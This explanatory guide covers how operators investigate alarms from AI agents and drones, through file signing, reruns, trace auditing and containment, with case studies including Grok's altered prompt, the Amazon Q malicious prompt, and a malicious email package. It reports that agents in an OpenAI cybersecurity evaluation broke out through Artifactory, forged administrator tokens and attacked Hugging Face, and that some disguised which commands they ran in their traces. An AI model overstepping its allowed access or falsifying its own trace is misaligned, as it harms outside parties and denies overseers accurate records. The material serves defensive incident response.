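An alarm shows only that a run was unusual, which does not by itself prove tampering. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no outsider had hijacked them. To find the cause, an operator can make four checks, starting with the quickest.

| Check | What a positive result establishes | What a negative result establishes |
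|---|---|---|
| Match the time against logged changes | A change coincides with the alarm and may explain it | No logged change explains the alarm, but an unlogged one might |
| Compare instructions, tools and model files with signed copies | Someone changed a file without approval, or forgot to log a release | The agent is running approved files, which may still contain a backdoor |
| Rerun the task on a clean copy | The suspect copy differs from the clean one in a way that affects its behaviour | The cause is in the inputs, in something both copies share, or in chance |
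| Read the content of the suspect steps | The agent received a malicious instruction or did something harmful | The recorded steps look harmless, but the record may be incomplete or false |

The order can change. If the alarm already names an unapproved email recipient, the operator should read that step first.

### Saving the evidence

Some of the evidence can disappear within minutes. ARMO, a security company, says investigators need to know what the agent was asked, which documents it looked up, which tools it used and in what order, and what it produced. A standard disk image of the machine contains none of this. Akto, another security company, adds the state of the agent's memory to the list.

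The operator should first copy the evidence that will disappear soonest. Restarting the agent erases its current conversation, and the agent may overwrite its own memory notes. An attacker can edit a web page after the agent has read it, so the operator needs a copy of the version the agent saw. Gateway logs, file hashes and records of which credentials the agent used generally last longer.

But a hijacked agent can do more damage while someone copies files. Reco, which also sells security software, advises containing the agent immediately if it is exposing sensitive data or making privileged changes, and collecting evidence first only if that adds little risk. Often the operator can do both, because revoking the agent's credentials cuts it off from email and databases but leaves its conversation intact for copying.

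### Matching the alarm to a change

Suppose an invoice agent slows down at 14:10, and the log shows that a developer switched its model at 14:05. The switch is a likely cause, and the operator can test this by running the old model on the same tasks.

A match is stronger evidence when the agent changes less often. With one update a week, a random hour has about a 0.6% chance of containing an update, so an update in the hour before an alarm is a strong lead. The chance rises to 34% with ten updates a day at random times, which makes a match weak evidence.

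Responders can also end an investigation too early if they assume that activity is acceptable once they know its source. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected a scan for open ports on its research network. According to a technical report by OpenAI, responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents being tested were using Artifactory, a store of software packages, as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation. Two weeks later, agents in further runs of the same evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

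### Comparing files with signed copies

An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the list of approved hashes. Digital signatures protect against this. Whoever approves a release signs its hash with a private key, which the attacker doesn't have, and the operator checks the signature with the matching public key.

The operator has to compare the contents of files, not their names. During the July incident, an agent made Artifactory use a trusted program image's name to store an image that the agent controlled. Checking the name alone would not have exposed the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload used it. The agent also must not have access to the private key. Agents in the same incident read the key that Artifactory used to sign access tokens, then forged administrator tokens that Artifactory accepted.

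A valid signature, like a matching hash, does not rule out instructions injected at run time, which leave the files unchanged, or a backdoor that was in the model before anyone signed it.

Drones need a further safeguard because tampered firmware could report the original firmware's hash. Remote attestation provides one by using a trusted chip that the firmware can't alter. It typically works as follows.

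1. As the drone starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it, and the chip stores the hashes.

2. The operator sends the drone a new random number.

3. The chip signs the random number and the stored hashes with a private key that never leaves it.

4. The operator checks the signature and the number, which together prove that the reply is genuine and recent, and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

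A mismatch is reason enough to keep the drone on the ground until someone explains it. A match shows only which software the drone loaded at start-up. Shrestha and colleagues describe buffer overflows, in which oversized input can make a program run an attacker's code, and this can happen without changing the stored firmware. Attestation also can't detect false satellite signals or a stolen control link. Repeating attestation in flight returns the same start-up hashes unless the drone also measures its software as it runs.

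### Signed workflows

Some agents download workflows, which are reusable plans that a shared service creates from many agents' past runs. The service's signature on a workflow does not protect these agents if an attacker controls the service. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) proposes that each agent sign the record of its own run instead. An agent that downloads a workflow also fetches some of the signed records behind it and verifies their signatures. A language model then checks whether those runs support each step of the workflow.

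The researchers tested the method against attacks that deleted, inserted, altered or reordered steps. These attacks cut agents' accuracy by up to 73 percentage points. The method caught 80% of the tampered workflows on average, but it also flagged about 15% of the valid ones. The false-positive rate ranged from 8% on one set of mathematics problems to 23% on a set of fact-checking tasks. A second set of results in the paper gives an average detection rate of 77.5% for the same checking model, which is inconsistent with the 80% figure.

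A valid signature proves that nobody altered a record after an agent signed it, but a compromised agent can sign a false record. The method therefore assumes that most agents are honest and uses a filter to remove bad records. The filter classified 92.8% of records correctly in a test where 90% were valid, so accepting every record would have been almost as accurate. Li and colleagues leave out attacks on tools and memory, and they tested the method only on benchmarks.

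### Rerunning the task

For a rerun, the operator installs a clean copy of the agent from a trusted source and gives it the same inputs as the suspect copy. Both copies should run on an isolated machine with simulated tools, so the test doesn't send real emails. The prompt should contain the original date in case a backdoor depends on it.

One rerun proves very little, because an agent can take different steps each time it receives the same input. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that traditional incident response wrongly assumes deterministic behaviour. An untampered agent that makes an odd tool call in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 6% chance of not making it in ten reruns. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the operator would need 59 reruns without the call. The operator should therefore run both copies many times and compare how often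 the behaviour occurs in each.

| Suspect copy | Clean copy with the same inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves often | Never misbehaves | A difference in the suspect copy's files, memory or settings |
| Misbehaves often | Misbehaves often | An injected instruction, or a flaw or backdoor in both copies |
| Never misbehaves | Never misbehaves | Chance, or a condition that the rerun did not reproduce |

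Changing one thing at a time narrows down the cause. If the clean copy starts misbehaving when it receives the suspect copy's memory, the memory is the cause. If both copies misbehave until the operator removes a particular invoice, the invoice contains either an injected instruction or a trigger. The operator may be able to tell which by reading the invoice, because an injected instruction has to describe what the model should do, whereas a trigger can be an ordinary reference number.

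### Reading the suspect steps

Content can provide the strongest evidence. If an agent reads a hidden instruction to forward a customer list and then forwards the list to a stranger, someone almost certainly hijacked it.

Harmless-looking content is less conclusive, because an agent can falsify its own trace. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents had worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained such a substitution, though always on a small scale. Investigators should therefore compare the trace with a record that the agent can't write to, such as a gateway log.

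Long traces are slow for people to read and expensive for a language model to read in full. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested a cheaper method. Simple rules select risky actions, such as sending data out after reading a sensitive file, and a language model examines each selected action before the agent carries it out. The same model tuned the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed attacks and false alarms.

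The test used 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| Auditing method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions selected by untuned rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions selected by tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned rules cut token use by 69% but lowered the detection rate by about nine percentage points. They also raised four false alarms instead of eight among 68 safe runs, but this improvement is less certain because the counts are so small. On a separate set of validation runs, the tuned rules wrongly flagged 24.2% of the safe ones.

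The detection rate also depends on Zhang and colleagues' choice to count refusals as alarms. The auditing model's provider sometimes refused a request because the trace contained harmful material. Of the tuned method's 59 detections, 14 came only from these refusals, and without them the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. The method also assumes that attackers can't falsify the trace. The unsafe runs came from malicious requests and careless mistakes rather than from tampering.

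An audit like this is more useful for checking an alarm than for proving that an agent is safe. Suppose 5% of an operator's alarms are real and the auditor's mistakes are independent of the original detector's. Based on the tuned rules' test results, a positive audit would raise the probability of an attack to 39%, and a negative one would lower it to 1.5%. Based on the validation results, a positive audit would raise it only to about 15%.

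Refusals also caused trouble in a real investigation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models refused to analyse the commands from the July attack, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. The model helped investigators work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. An operator should choose and test a model for this purpose before an incident.

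### Choosing a response

The response should match the strength of the evidence and the harm the agent could do. Minor, reversible steps need less evidence than disruptive ones.

| Response | When to use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Log more content | After one unexplained alarm with no sign of harm | Any attack continues |
| Reduce permissions | After repeated alarms, or one alarm from an agent with broad access | The agent can still misuse its remaining access |
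| Pause the agent | When a signed file doesn't match, or harm may be continuing | Legitimate work stops |
| Isolate the agent from the network and other agents | When there is strong evidence of tampering | Systems that depend on the agent may fail |
| Revoke and replace credentials | When an attacker may have seen or used them | Other programs that share the credentials stop working |

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests switching an agent to read-only tools and requiring human approval for high-impact actions, which allows some work to continue. But read-only access doesn't stop all data theft, since an agent that can open web pages can put stolen data in the addresses it requests.

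An operator doesn't have to start with the mildest response. If an agent is sending out passwords, the operator should revoke its access and replace the passwords immediately.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) also lists reverting to an earlier model. This won't help if the earlier model contains the same backdoor, so the operator should first find out when the tampering began. The framework recommends testing the repaired system before returning it to service. Those tests should include the task that raised the alarm.

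Incomplete containment can fail within days. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory system offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It also blocked the vulnerable routes and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 9 July, an agent had reached the internet through a different flaw in Artifactory. On 19 July, agents in another run found signing-key material left over from the earlier attacks and used it to create new administrator credentials. Replacing passwords isn't enough when an attacker may have copied a signing key.

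Someone also needs the authority to stop an agent without a long discussion. The Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to decide in advance who has it. CyberScoop reports that, under new rules, OpenAI's staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and work will pause automatically if the issue remains unresolved. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody decided to stop it.

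### Responding to a drone in flight

Stopping a software agent usually just delays its work, but stopping a drone's motors makes it fall. Even a pause can be dangerous, because hovering drains the battery and most fixed-wing drones can't hover. Replacing the control link's encryption key mid-flight could lock out the legitimate pilot.

A safe response avoids relying on the part that may be compromised.

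| Suspected part | Response to avoid | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | An automatic return to base that uses the same false position | A landing guided by a pilot or by cameras |
| Control link | Cutting the link when the drone has no other instructions | Switching to a separate link, or to a landing plan stored before take-off |
| AI model that chooses the route | Letting the model choose where to land | Handing control to a basic autopilot with a fixed landing site |
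| Firmware | Assuming that the drone will obey commands | Clearing people from the area and using an independent safety device if continuing is more dangerous |

An attacker may also want the drone to land. Shrestha and colleagues say attackers captured an American RQ-170 drone by jamming and falsifying its GPS signals to make it land, although that explanation is disputed. If theft is a serious risk, the operator should choose landing sites that staff can reach quickly.

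Emergency procedures may conflict with the need for evidence. According to Shrestha and colleagues, a drone's procedures may include deleting sensitive flight data. The operator can preserve the evidence by transmitting an encrypted copy during the flight. After landing, staff should copy any data held in temporary memory before switching the drone off.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked Grok about a player's statistics. Users noticed the problem because the replies were public and obviously off-topic.

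xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Neowin reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process and that the company did not say who made it.

A monitor that compared the subject of each question with the subject of its answer could have detected the change, even though latency and token counts might have stayed normal. A sudden rise in replies about one topic would have been another sign. Comparing the running prompt with a signed copy would have confirmed the problem within minutes, since the text had changed without an approved release.

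xAI responded by publishing its system prompts. It also promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, according to Gonzales, writing for the technology site eWeek. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders examine its wording, but they can't tell whether Grok is actually using that version. A signed hash from the running system would be better evidence, provided that whoever changed the prompt couldn't also sign it.

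### The malicious prompt in Amazon's Q extension

In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to the Amazon Q extension, an AI coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token in the build system had excessive permissions. The attacker used it to add the malicious code to the public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

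Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) describes commands meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code ran when the extension started and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line tool, but a syntax error made the call fail.

The first version of the AWS bulletin acknowledged that security researchers had reported the change. Users' telemetry would have shown very little, perhaps an error when the extension started. Amazon's build logs were more promising, because they could have shown a code change made with a token that nobody had a reason to use for that purpose.

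A customer who followed the first three checks might have concluded that nothing was wrong. The alarm would have coincided with an official update, and the files would have matched Amazon's release. A rerun would probably have looked normal because the malicious code didn't work. Comparing the code in version 1.84.0 with the previous version would have revealed the malicious change. Amazon could have found it before release by checking that a reviewer had approved every change. AWS later published the hash of the compromised version, so users can now identify copies to remove.

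### The package that copied users' emails

Postmark-mcp was a package that let AI agents send emails through the delivery service Postmark. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that one added line of code in version 1.0.16 sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Koi's software, which looks for suspicious changes in new versions of packages, had flagged the version.

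The package wasn't Postmark's, and Postmark said it had never published its own version on npm, the public index that hosted the package. Asking Postmark about the publisher before installation would have exposed the impersonation, even while the code was still harmless.

Accounts of the package's history differ. Koi describes a tool that worked properly for 15 versions and could have earned trust over months. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, users had at most two days of clean telemetry to use as a baseline.

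The agent's trace would have looked normal, because the agent called the right tool with the right recipient and the tool added the hidden address afterwards. Even a gateway between the agent and the tool would have missed the extra copy. The evidence was in the tool's outgoing traffic and in the email provider's logs, where a single unexpected recipient would have confirmed the theft. The package's author removed it from npm after Koi got in touch, but this did not remove it from computers where it was already installed.

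### When telemetry raised the first alarm

Telemetry raised the first alarm about an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. A language model was sorting the company's security alerts, and a combination of related signals revealed the intrusion. By then, the attackers had moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

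OpenAI's telemetry raised three alarms about its agents. The first was for the port scan on 27 June. On 5 July, an outage in Artifactory led responders to an unauthorised administrator account, and on 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual calls to identity services. All three alarms came from monitoring the computers and networks around the agents, and none concerned slow answers or poor work. Neither company was dealing with an agent that an outsider had hijacked.

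The two companies got their final confirmation by comparing records. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, unaware that its agents were responsible for the break-in. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its investigation, and its records contained the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.
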